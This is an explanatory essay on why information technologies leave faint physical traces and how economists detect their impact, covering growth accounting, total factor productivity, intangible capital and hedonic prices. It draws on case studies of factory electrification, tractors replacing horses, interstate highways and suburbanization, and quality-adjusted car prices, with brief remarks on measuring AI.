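# Why information technologies leave faint physical traces, and how their economic impact is detected

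## What a physical trace is, and how a technology's effect is measured

The physical trace of a technology is whatever it leaves that a person could count, such as buildings, roads, wires, machines, or stables left empty because the horses have gone. A visitor to an American town in the 1930s could tell within minutes that its people had cars and electric light, because the paved streets, filling stations and lamp poles were easy to see. In the 1990s, the town's bank, insurers and parts warehouse kept their records in databases, programs that let staff store records once and then search or combine them. A visitor could not have told this by looking, because the offices looked much as they had before.

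The telegraph, the spreadsheet and the internet resemble the database in this respect. They left some things to count, such as telegraph poles and fibre-optic cable, but they mostly changed how people worked. Economists and historians have therefore had to look for their effects in records of prices, output, hours and jobs, and have often disagreed about what those records show. AI raises the same difficulty. Its data centres are easy to see, but much of the work it might change happens in offices and homes that may not look any different.

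A physical trace can be measured by counting units, such as miles of road or wire, square feet of factory floor, or numbers of horses. It can also be measured by adding up values. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles the national accounts, estimates the value of the country's fixed assets, which BEA's *Glossary* defines as produced assets that their owners use repeatedly in production for more than a year. Fixed assets consist of structures and equipment, which are physical traces, and intellectual property products, such as software, which have no physical form.

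Physical counts can catch changes that monetary accounts miss. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, imagine input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from the others, for the age of steam. The tables would have shown growing inputs of steam engines and growing output of cotton, but not the arrival of the factory system. Detecting that required counting new factories and textile workers living in towns, and databases gave statisticians no equivalent of the factory to count.

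### Terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a period, less the value of intermediate inputs, the goods and services that producers buy and use up along the way. Haskel (2019), in *Capitalism without capital*, explained the subtraction with an economy that makes steel and cars, where adding the value of all the steel to the value of all the cars counts the steel in the cars twice. Navigation software that the car company writes for its models serves many cars over many years without being used up, so it is capital, and GDP should include it.

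Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because of a new technology, but also because workers are better trained or have more equipment each.

A price deflator is the price index that turns spending in money into a quantity of output. If spending on computers stays at $100 million while the index for computers halves, statisticians record twice the output of computers. Any error in the index therefore causes an equal and opposite error in measured output, and errors are likely when products improve quickly. Hedonic price indexes, which price a product's characteristics, are one attempt to correct this. In 1996 an official US commission estimated that missed quality improvements were adding 0.6 percentage points a year to measured consumer price inflation. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, calculated that if all prices had carried that error since 1774, the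 estimate of average American income in that year would fall from $765 to $202 in 1992 dollars. Hulten considered that figure dubiously small, which suggests a limit to how large the quality bias could have been.

Intangible capital means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, training and reorganised work. The CFA Institute's *Capitalism without Capital*, a review of a book by Haskel and Stian Westlake, compares a gym today with a famous one that opened in Los Angeles in 1965. The two look much alike, but some of today's classes follow programmes that a company in New Zealand designs and owns. Haskel put Microsoft's tangible capital in 2016 at $5 billion and its accumulated research and development at $85 billion. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reported in July 2026 that intangible investment in 29 economies had passed $10 trillion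 in 2025, nearly 13% of their GDP. National accounts leave out more than 60% of this investment, according to WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), because the accounting rules do not count things like brands and design as investment. A firm that spends heavily on intangible assets can look unproductive at first and very productive later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

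A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Much of the gain from such a technology comes outside the industry that makes it, so no single industry's figures will include all of it.

### Growth accounting

Economists most often look for the effect of technology on a whole economy through growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into contributions from capital, from labour, and from a remainder. They call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP). Robert Solow gave the method its modern form in 1957, starting from a production function:

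Q = A × F(K, L)

Output Q is a function of capital K and labour L, multiplied by a term A. When A rises, the same machines and hours of work produce more. Differentiating with respect to time shows that the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A plus the growth rates of capital and labour, each weighted by its output elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%.

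Nobody can observe those elasticities directly. Solow got round this by assuming that markets are competitive, so that each input earns the value of what its last unit adds. If p is the price of output and r is what a unit of capital earns in a year, then r = p × ∂Q/∂K. Capital's share of income, rK/pQ, is then equal to (∂Q/∂K) × (K/Q), which is exactly the elasticity. Income shares are something accountants can observe. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, the two shares add up to 1, and the formula becomes:

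TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and that capital receives 0.35 of income and labour 0.65. Capital contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the remainder, 3 − 1.4 − 0.65 = 0.95%. Labour productivity grew by 3 − 1 = 2%. Capital per hour grew by 4 − 1 = 3%, which contributed 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points of that 2%, and TFP growth contributed the other 0.95.

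Real figures are close to these. For American private business outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports growth of 2.6% in output, 2.7% in capital and 1.1% in labour input, which is hours adjusted for the age and education of the workforce. Capital and labour together grew by 1.7%, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. A year earlier, TFP had contributed 1.5 points to the growth of labour productivity. Technical progress probably did not slow by half in twelve months, and the agency itself treats productivity as a long-run measure, so one year's residual is weak evidence of the pace of technical progress.

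Even a long series of residuals cannot be used to identify the technology behind them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, lists technological change as one source of TFP growth alongside better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses. Hulten notes that the residual also includes such things as measurement error and unrecorded inputs, and quotes the economist Moses Abramovitz, who in 1956 called it a "measure of our ignorance". If firms buy databases and also learn to manage their stock better in the same decade, the subtraction yields one number for the combined effect. Where firms have enough market power to charge more than their marginal cost, income shares no longer equal elasticities and the residual is a biased measure of A.

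Some of a technology's effect may also lie outside the residual. Growth accountants credit whatever firms buy as capital to capital, at the rate the market pays for it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, intellectual property products (mainly research and packaged software) contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7 percent growth in capital input in 2024. Looking for software's effect only in the residual would miss that part. Linking a technology to a period of growth takes evidence from elsewhere about when the technology spread and which industries or firms adopted it.

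### Four candidate reasons for a faint trace

Four explanations might account for the faint traces of information technologies, and they can be tested against the historical cases. More than one may apply to the same technology.

Information technologies may need little equipment of their own. Growth accounting calculates a type of capital's contribution to economic growth by multiplying its share of income by its growth rate, so even very fast-growing capital contributes little if its share is tiny. If computers earned 1% of national income and their stock grew by 20% a year, they would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Triplett (1998) reviewed the explanations economists had offered, starting with the view that computers were not everywhere in any economically meaningful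 sense because they made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. But a technology that takes up little of an economy's capital may also have done little for the economy, in which case its faint trace reflects a small effect.

Information technologies may instead let firms use existing capital more fully. American trucking is the clearest example. Hubbard, in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, estimated that by 1997 advanced on-board computers had raised capacity utilization by 13% among the trucks that carried them and by 3% across the industry. The gain among adopters was larger than in 1992, which suggests that hauliers needed time to learn to use the computers, and it varied widely by type of haul. The same freight could now move with about 3% fewer trucks, so the only change visible from the roadside might have been slightly less traffic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics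 estimates capital from past investment, so it counts a full truck the same as a half-empty one, and the gain shows up in TFP. When a technology saves equipment in this way, its largest physical effect may be that less equipment gets built. Historians try to value such effects with the social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best technology.

Firms may also buy information technologies as intermediate inputs, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. Suppose a law firm starts paying $100,000 a year for research software while its sales stay at $1 million. Leaving aside the software company's own purchases, its value added rises by $100,000, the law firm's falls by the same amount, and GDP does not change. If the lawyers then handle the same cases in fewer hours, GDP still does not change, and the gain appears only as hours saved in the legal industry, where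 people are unlikely to credit the software company. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that surveys group these services with other software.

Finally, many users pay nothing. GDP is a sum of market values, so a service with no price adds nothing directly to household consumption. Coyle and Poquiz estimated that in May 2025 only about 3% of the 400 million people who used OpenAI's products each week subscribed to its standard paid service. Economists call the value users get beyond what they pay consumer surplus, and they have to estimate it by other means.

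### Spending, use and effect

A record of a technology may be a record of spending on it, of its use, or of its effect, and people arguing about technology often go wrong by mistaking one for another. In the trucking case, spending is what hauliers paid for on-board computers, use is the number of trucks that carried them, and effect is the fuller loads. One can rise without the others. For example, firms can buy software that their staff ignore, and people can use a free service heavily.

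Records of use are often cruder than they look. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, in which 20% and 19% of firms said they were using or testing AI. The similar results are reassuring, but surveys of this kind typically measure whether a firm uses AI, not how much. A company where one accountant uses AI counts the same as a company that has reorganized all its office work around it.

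Effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the technology. Researchers get closest with a natural experiment, an event that changes people's access to something and is outside their control. The opening of a telegraph cable can serve as one, since the merchants who depended on it did not choose the day it began to work. Researchers can then compare outcomes before and after the event, or between people with and without access. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2021* (2021), which announced a prize for work on such methods, compares natural experiments to clinical trials but warns that their data are difficult to interpret because the same change affects people differently. A natural experiment can tie an effect to a cause among the people it affected, but it does not by itself give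 a total for the economy, while growth accounting gives a total without identifying the cause.

Claims about transformative AI are claims about its effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines the term as a technology-driven economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and far faster. Its main example is an economy in which a shortage of labour no longer limits output, and growth comes from intelligent machines that multiply and improve themselves. AI that only sold well or had many users would not meet this definition.

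The Lab follows twelve statistical series and describes them as direct measures of economic impact. Output growth and productivity growth clearly are, but some of the others fit that description less well. The share of information-processing equipment in the stock of business equipment, for example, measures what firms have bought. The Lab also includes electricity generation, because explosive growth would probably need more power, whereas Coyle and Poquiz recommend electricity output as an indicator of how much people use AI. Their reading is safer, since a data centre draws the same current whether or not its answers make anyone more productive.

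## Electrification: factories rebuilt around the electric motor

Electrification left one of the largest physical traces of any technology. Power stations and transmission lines went up across the United States from the 1880s, and manufacturers replaced steam engines with electric motors. Electricity supplied less than 10% of the horsepower in American factories in 1900 and almost 80% by 1930, according to Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025). Economists still disagree about how long electric motors took to raise factory productivity.

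### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to reconstruct the change. A factory of the 1880s usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel rods called line shafts. These were about three inches thick, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceiling, and other belts carried it down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were working, and turning it used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room.

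Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895, for example, a motor in the basement of a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Owners who made such swaps were often unhappy with how little they saved, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

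During the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. A firm with group drive could run one department at night without turning the shafts in all the others, and could place departments more freely. The Keating Wheel Company's factory of 1897 had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, where machines would have been very awkward to drive by belts from one shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but this barely reduced the cost of a finished product, because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of it.

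The last step was unit drive, with one motor on each machine. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so their shared motor could be fairly small, but a machine with its own motor needed one big enough for its heaviest work. Total motor capacity was therefore often five to seven times as large. But without overhead shafts, firms could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the rest. Cranes could travel overhead, the light was better, and roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses in the same building.

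In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized what manufacturers were saying about electric drive. They often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from people who spoke at technical meetings, and Devine thinks the advocates of unit drive at those meetings were well ahead of ordinary practice.

### What officials counted

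Devine used census horsepower counts to calculate the share of machine-driving capacity that electric motors provided. He compared this share with productivity estimates that the economist John Kendrick had published in 1961.

| US manufacturing | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
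| Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |
| Horsepower per unit of capital (1879 = 100) | 75 | 76 | 71 | 96 |

Officials also recorded where factories got their electricity. In 1909 factories themselves generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity. Ten years later, 57% of the capacity ran on electricity bought from utilities, whose power stations had by then outgrown all other industrial generating plant combined. Evidence about buildings is less systematic. Devine relies on the technical press, which began to publish detailed descriptions of very large factories as electric drive spread.

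None of these counts distinguished a motor that turned a hundred feet of shafting from one bolted to a lathe, an arrangement called unit drive. Devine found that nobody had collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed power, so he inferred from other evidence that unit drive did not predominate until after the First World War. Engineers were still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines around a built-in motor, and utility power became widely available only in the 1910s.

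The last row of the table supports him indirectly. Unit drive needs far more motor capacity than group drive, and horsepower per unit of capital barely changed for three decades before rising by more than a third in the 1920s. But part of that rise came about because factories that bought their electricity no longer needed to own generating plant.

### A pause of three decades, then a surge

The two productivity rows of the table show little benefit from motors before 1919. Output per unit of capital was falling, and output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) describes a pause of about three decades in which manufacturing's total factor productivity (TFP), its output relative to inputs of capital and labour, grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year.

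In Kendrick's figures for that unusual decade, manufacturing output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by 8%. In growth accounting, if capital receives 0.35 of income and labour 0.65, the changes in the two inputs almost cancel, so TFP accounts for practically all the growth.

Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* offered an explanation for the delay and compared it with the slow payoff from computers. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.) He argued that the large gains came from redesigning the factory, which manufacturers needed a long time to learn how to do. David and Wright gave more weight to the old plants. A mill built around shafts and a steam engine still worked, and replacing it before it wore out did not pay, so many owners added motors to what they had. Large numbers of firms built plants designed for unit drive only when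 investment boomed in the 1920s. These plants often had a single storey, with materials moving in a line from one end to the other.

David and Wright also point to the supply of electricity. Utility rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, after which buying electricity became attractive to far more firms. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) attributes part of the falling cost to power stations using less coal, down from 7.3 pounds per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 3.4 pounds in 1917.

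David offered two pieces of statistical evidence. First, productivity growth in manufacturing picked up at about the time electric motors reached half of the capacity for driving machinery. Second, across 15 industries, growth in motors running on electricity generated inside the plant accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much productivity growth accelerated. The sample is small, and the correlation could have other causes. Edquist and Henrekson still found the relationship when they used Kendrick's productivity estimates, but they found no clear one among Swedish industries, where the branches that added the most motor capacity did not have the fastest productivity growth.

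The breadth of the surge is better evidence of a general cause. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups between 1909–19 and 1919–29, and the exception, transport equipment, had already been growing exceptionally fast. The amount of capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. It fell more in industries that electrified more, as expected from a technology that saves floor space, shafting and idle time.

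Besides electricity, other broad changes affected factories in that decade. Mass immigration from Europe had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914, but war and then legislation ended it. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labour pushed firms to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and organize them better, and that this combined with the new factory designs to produce the surge. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, mentions another possible cause, the large companies run by salaried managers that the historian Alfred Chandler described, which matured at about the same time.

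The TFP residual contains all of these influences. Damron notes that economists using growth accounting have credited electrification with between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in 1919–29. However, *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity's military effects, cites Ristuccia and Solomou, who question whether electrification brought the productivity benefits that others attribute to it.

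### Counties near waterfalls

To separate the effect of motors from these other influences, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, looked for places that got cheap electricity early because of their geography. Early utilities could not send power far at reasonable cost, and hydroelectric plants produced it much more cheaply than most steam stations. Factories within about 70 km of a hydroelectric plant therefore paid less for electricity, but those farther away did not.

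Being near a waterfall might help a factory in other ways, so the researchers did not simply compare counties. They also used the fact that some industries, such as flour milling and iron and steel, needed far more power than others before electrification began. For each census year they estimated an equation of this form:

productivity growth since 1890 = γ × (industry's power use in 1890 × hydropower nearby) + industry effect + county effect + error

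The industry effect removes changes that affected an industry, such as flour milling, everywhere, and the county effect removes changes that affected all industries in a county. The coefficient γ measures whether power-intensive industries pulled further ahead of other industries in counties near hydropower than elsewhere. The data cover 142 industries in 134 areas, mostly large urban counties, between 1890 and 1940.

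By 1900, nearby hydropower had raised labour productivity by 4% in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use relative to one at the 25th percentile. This gap grew to about 11% by 1920 and then stayed roughly constant until 1940. It did not exist in 1880, before factories had electric motors, as one would expect if electricity caused it.

When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored geography and compared industries nationally, the gains did not appear until 1930, much as David would have predicted. They concluded that the national data show a long lag because few factories could buy cheap power, and that reorganizing a plant was a smaller obstacle than historians had thought. One of their examples is a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which could not use the river beside it for mechanical power because the bank was too steep. From 1894 it ran on alternating-current motors that General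 Electric had designed for it, reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had built before.

The evidence for gains as early as 1900 is weaker than the evidence for gains by 1920. The researchers located hydroelectric plants mainly from a 1912 map, and some of those plants may not have been running in 1900. When they instead used a 1900 list of 44 stations, which they consider less reliable, the estimates became much noisier but still showed a gain by 1920.

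Combined with the estimates of electricity use, the result for 1920 implies that 1% more electric horsepower per unit of value added raised labour productivity by 1.5%. That ratio could not have held over the whole period, because electric horsepower per worker rose about a hundredfold between 1890 and 1910 in the average industry. Cheap hydropower probably helped factories in ways that the horsepower figures miss, or the figures are too noisy to give a reliable ratio.

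### Cotton mills in North Carolina

Damron studied individual factories. The original census returns for these years no longer exist, so he assembled records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 from the state labour department's yearly reports on manufacturers. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926.

Electrified mills were more productive on average, but well-run mills might have been quicker to electrify. Damron therefore compared each mill's productivity before and after it adopted electricity, using mills that did not change their power source in those years as the benchmark. Adoption raised output per worker by about 10% and TFP by about 9%. This method accounts for lasting differences between mills, but not for changes that happened at the same time as electrification, such as the arrival of a new manager.

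Damron then looked for the source of the gain. Electrified mills used about 12% more horsepower and 7% more spindles per worker, which explains little of it. They were no more likely to run a night shift, and he found no significant improvement in the quality of their cloth and yarn. Factory layout is therefore the most likely explanation, though he could not observe layouts directly. Mills that used only electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced about 1% more. This supports David's view that old equipment limited the gains, but it compares different mills rather than the same mills over time.

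After electrification, the best-paid men in a mill earned about 4.5% more and the best-paid women about 3% more, while pay at the bottom did not change. Damron also followed 1,140 factories in other industries from 1915 to 1920. In those that electrified, average wages rose by about 17% and output per worker by about 25%. The share of output paid to workers fell by 1.7 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. When he compared all the factories in those industries without following them over time, the share was 3.7 points lower in electrified factories, though this gap may partly reflect which firms chose to electrify.

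Fiszbein and colleagues also find that labour's share fell near hydropower, but the fall is statistically significant only for 1920. In their data, electrification replaced craftsmen with less skilled production workers and raised employment where firms were small but not where they were large. Labour's share of national income was rising in this period, so any downward pressure from electricity was too weak to show in the total.

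### Fast gains for adopters, slow gains for the country

Factories that adopted electricity could have gained quickly even though national productivity figures took a long time to rise. If adopters gain 10% at once but only a twentieth of factories have adopted, average productivity rises by 0.5%, too little to notice in a national series. Damron's evidence on which factories waited fits this explanation. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity. Corporations were more likely to have it than small proprietors, mainly because they had more capital. Nearly all new cotton mills after 1915 chose electricity, while owners of existing mills had already invested in steam or water power. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

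But slow adoption cannot explain the whole pattern. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade. If each factory's productivity rose once, when it switched, manufacturing TFP should have grown at similar rates in both decades. Edquist and Henrekson report growth of about 0.2% a year in the first and 5.1% in the second.

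The estimated gains are also too small to explain the surge. If plants with a quarter of the country's factory power each gained the 9% that Damron estimates, manufacturing TFP would have risen by a little over 2% during the 1920s. It actually rose by more than 60%. Cotton mills may have gained less than other factories, but the gap is very wide. Most of the surge must have come from plants that already had motors and learned to use them better, from new plants with new layouts, or from causes other than electricity, such as expensive labour.

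The county comparisons cannot show which of these mattered most, because their industry and county effects remove any improvement that all factories shared, and the surge of the 1920s was widely shared. The newer studies are good evidence against the idea that a factory with motors had to wait decades to benefit. Much of David's explanation is still compatible with them, particularly his point that owners kept old plants because the plants still worked.

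### The companies that made the motors

Edquist and Henrekson report that TFP in American electric machinery grew by 3.5% a year in 1919–29, well below the 5.1% for manufacturing as a whole. When computers spread later, by contrast, productivity grew fastest among the companies making the new equipment.

Statisticians had no hedonic (quality-adjusted) price indexes for motors, so they probably undercounted what the motor makers produced. Prices of 3 to 15 horsepower motors from the Swedish manufacturer Luth & Rosén fell by about 70% between 1919 and 1929, while Swedish consumer prices fell by 37%, so in real terms a motor cost about half as much in 1929. A 15-horsepower motor was cheaper in 1929 than a 7.5-horsepower motor had been in 1919. Edquist deflated the output of Sweden's electric machinery industry with a quality-corrected index and found that its labour productivity grew by 12.1%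 a year in 1920–29.

Swedish prices are only indirect evidence about American ones, and prices can fall because of greater competition as well as more efficient production. Edquist and Henrekson still regard the weak American figure as a puzzle. But an error of this kind would also affect the industries that bought motors. If statisticians undercounted the motors a cotton mill installed, they would have understated the growth of its capital and credited part of the motor maker's productivity gains to the mill's TFP.

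Across the economy as a whole, productivity growth matches the spread of electrification poorly. Edquist and Henrekson's figures for American business outside farming show TFP growing quickly in 1889–1901, when electric motors drove almost no machinery, and more slowly in 1901–19, when their share of factory power rose above half. The national productivity figures available in 1919 would therefore have shown no sign of a benefit from electricity. In the 1920s, TFP in the private economy rose by about 22%, or 2% a year. This was less than half the rate in manufacturing, because factories were only one part of the economy and other parts, especially farms, gained far less.

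## Cars: roads, horses and prices corrected for quality

Cars, trucks and tractors left an even heavier physical trace than electric motors, because they changed roads, towns and farmland as well as workplaces. The United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 198,400 in 1908, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years* (1997). Cain, in *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type*, gives 944,000 for 1912, more than a hundred times the 1900 figure. By 1929 car makers and their suppliers of bodies and parts added more value than any other manufacturing industry.

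Roads changed along with cars. In *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, Raff and Trajtenberg (1996) describe roads at the turn of the century as dusty in dry weather and hardly usable in wet weather. By 1940 paved roads ran all over the country, and suburbs had grown up in places that trains and trolleys did not reach.

### Horses, tractors and farmland

Horses disappeared from cities before they disappeared from farms. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report about 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, while the number of tractors rose from about one million in 1929 to more than 4.5 million.

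A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, including 14 million acres for animals in cities and mines. By 1960 they needed 5 million. Around 1910, farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which later went to cattle.

Feed that farmers grew for their own horses was an intermediate input, so it added nothing to GDP, but wheat or milk from the same land did. Switching land from feed to wheat or milk could therefore raise farm output without anyone tracing the gain to engines. This was a gross gain, since farmers now had to buy machines and fuel. In 1955 they spent about $2.2 billion on tractors, including fuel and repairs, or 6% of their production and living expenses.

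Different ways of counting give different impressions of how fast tractors spread:

| US farms | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 14% | 23% | 47% | 72% |
| Farms with a horse or mule | 80% | 72% | 54% | 31% |
| Tractors' share of draft power | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| Total draft power (million horsepower) | 27 | 39 | 63 | 89 |

Fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor in 1940, yet tractors already provided about two-thirds of the power available for pulling. Larger farms tended to buy first, and nearly a fifth of all farms kept both tractors and animals. Total power more than tripled over the three decades on roughly the same area of harvested cropland, so farmers were using tractors for much more than replacing horses.

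Motor vehicles saved more farm labour than one might expect from their numbers. Officials estimated that in 1944 tractors saved about 1.7 billion hours of farm work compared with 1917–21, equal to the work of 850,000 people. Nearly half of those hours had been spent looking after animals. Cars and trucks saved farmers another 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel.

For the years after 1944, Olmstead and Rhode had to divide the labour saved between tractors and the new harvesting machines that depended on them. They cautiously assumed that tractors accounted for three-quarters of the labour saved before the harvest and none of that saved during it, which comes to 1.74 billion hours a year by 1959. A more generous assumption gives 2.65 billion. Even the cautious figure, added to the saving up to 1944, implies that tractors were responsible for more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment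 between 1910 and 1960.

### Highways and city centres

Between 1950 and 1990 the population of large American central cities, measured within their 1950 boundaries, fell 17%, while that of their metropolitan areas grew 72%. Over the same period the interstate system grew from 341 miles of limited-access road to 43,420. The highways made it easier to live in a suburb and work in the city. But people also left cities for other reasons, such as crime, and states may have built highways to serve suburbs that were already growing.

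*Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) uses a 1947 highway plan as a natural experiment. The federal roads commissioner approved 37,324 miles of highway to connect distant cities for trade and national defence, and the law behind the plan did not mention local commuting. Some cities were due to get several highways simply because they were near other large cities.

For 139 metropolitan areas, Baum-Snow counted rays, his term for limited-access highways running from the central business district to the suburbs. A highway that passes through the centre makes two rays. He then estimated an equation of this form:

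change in log central-city population, 1950–90 = β × new rays + controls + error

Baum-Snow controlled for the city's radius, the growth of the whole metropolitan area and a measure of incomes. If he had used only the rays that states actually built, β might have reflected the effect of suburban growth on highway building. He therefore used the 1947 plan as an instrumental variable. He predicted each city's new rays from the number planned, finding that each planned ray led to about half an actual one, and then related population to the predicted number.

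In a simple comparison of cities, each additional ray was associated with a 6% smaller central-city population. Using the instrument raised the estimate to about 12%. Baum-Snow also compared the same cities across decades and settled on 9% per ray, or about 18% for a highway passing through the centre. He calculated that without the interstates, central-city population would have grown by 8% instead of falling by 17%.

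In the main check, the plan did not predict population changes between 1910 and 1950, before the highways existed, so it is unlikely that planners had simply sent highways to cities that were already emptying. The size of the effect is less certain. When Baum-Snow also counted highways that served only the suburbs, the instrumental-variable estimate fell to about 7% per ray. He considers this a lower bound, since such highways should do less to draw people out of the centre.

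Estimates for 1950–70 alone were about half as large as those for the full forty years. People took a long time to move, partly because houses last for decades, so a researcher studying the question in 1970 would have found a much smaller effect.

Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008) praised parts of the study but argued that building highways into central cities was not a major cause of suburbanization. By Baum-Snow's own estimate, highways account for only about a third of the decline in central cities relative to their metropolitan areas, which allows for other causes. He could not tell how much of the effect came from families moving and how much from employers moving. Central cities had half of metropolitan jobs in 1950 and less than a third in 1990.

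### Roads and productivity

Road building and productivity tended to rise and fall together in the United States after the Second World War. Roads may have made firms more productive, but a more productive country can also afford more roads. Fernald (1999), in *Roads to Prosperity?*, separated these explanations by comparing industries. If roads raise productivity, industries that use many vehicles should gain most from them, whereas there is no obvious reason for those industries to do better if productivity growth leads governments to build roads. In an early version of the study, he measured an industry's reliance on roads by its stock of trucks and cars relative to its output, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

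Fernald found that when the growth of the road network sped up or slowed down, productivity growth changed more in industries with more vehicles. Like the comparison of electricity-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants, this method measures relative gains more directly than it measures the total national gain.

He concluded that the interstate system was highly productive but that a second one would not be. The first fast road between two cities replaces a slow journey, but another beside it saves little time unless the first is full. The interstates therefore gave productivity a one-time boost in the 1950s and 1960s, and the end of that boost explains much of the later slowdown. The dates are plausible, since by Baum-Snow's figures about 68% of the 1990 mileage was open by 1970, though new roads kept opening after most of the gain was over.

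### Pricing a better car

A count of cars doesn't measure how much cars improved between 1906 and 1940. Economists developed the hedonic price index largely to deal with this problem. A. T. Court introduced it in a 1939 study of car prices, and it became the standard approach after Zvi Griliches took it up in 1961. Economists have since used it for computers and software.

Suppose that in one year a 30-horsepower car costs $1,000 and a 40-horsepower car, otherwise identical, costs $1,200. The next year the maker puts the stronger engine in the basic model and still charges $1,000, so a 40-horsepower car is now 17% cheaper. If buyers spend $1 billion on the basic model in both years, a statistician who uses its sticker price records no growth in output, while one who uses the price of a 40-horsepower car records 20% growth, because $1,000 now buys a car that cost $1,200 the year before.

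Real cars differ in many ways at once, so economists use a regression. Raff and Trajtenberg collected prices and specifications for more than 11,000 models from the trade press, covering every second year from 1906 to 1940. For each pair of neighbouring years in their data they estimated:

log price = constant + b₁ × wheelbase + b₂ × engine size + other features + a × (1 if the later year, otherwise 0)

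The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how price varied with size and power. The other features included the type of clutch, brakes and rear axle. The coefficient a measures the change in price between the two years for a car with the same characteristics, and the percentage change is eᵃ − 1. Between 1908 and 1910, for example, a was −0.29 after adjusting for general inflation, so comparable cars became about 25% cheaper.

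| Average price of a new car, in 1993 dollars | 1906 | 1910 | 1914 | 1918 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not corrected for quality | 52,640 | 39,860 | 44,242 | 24,875 | 20,702 | 16,565 |
| Corrected for quality | 52,640 | 27,583 | 20,424 | 12,160 | 7,896 | 8,107 |

Car prices fell by 69% between 1906 and 1940, and by 85%, or about 5% a year, when corrected for quality. Raff and Trajtenberg attribute roughly 60% of the corrected fall to cheaper manufacturing and 40% to better cars, but warn that makers also cut costs by simplifying designs.

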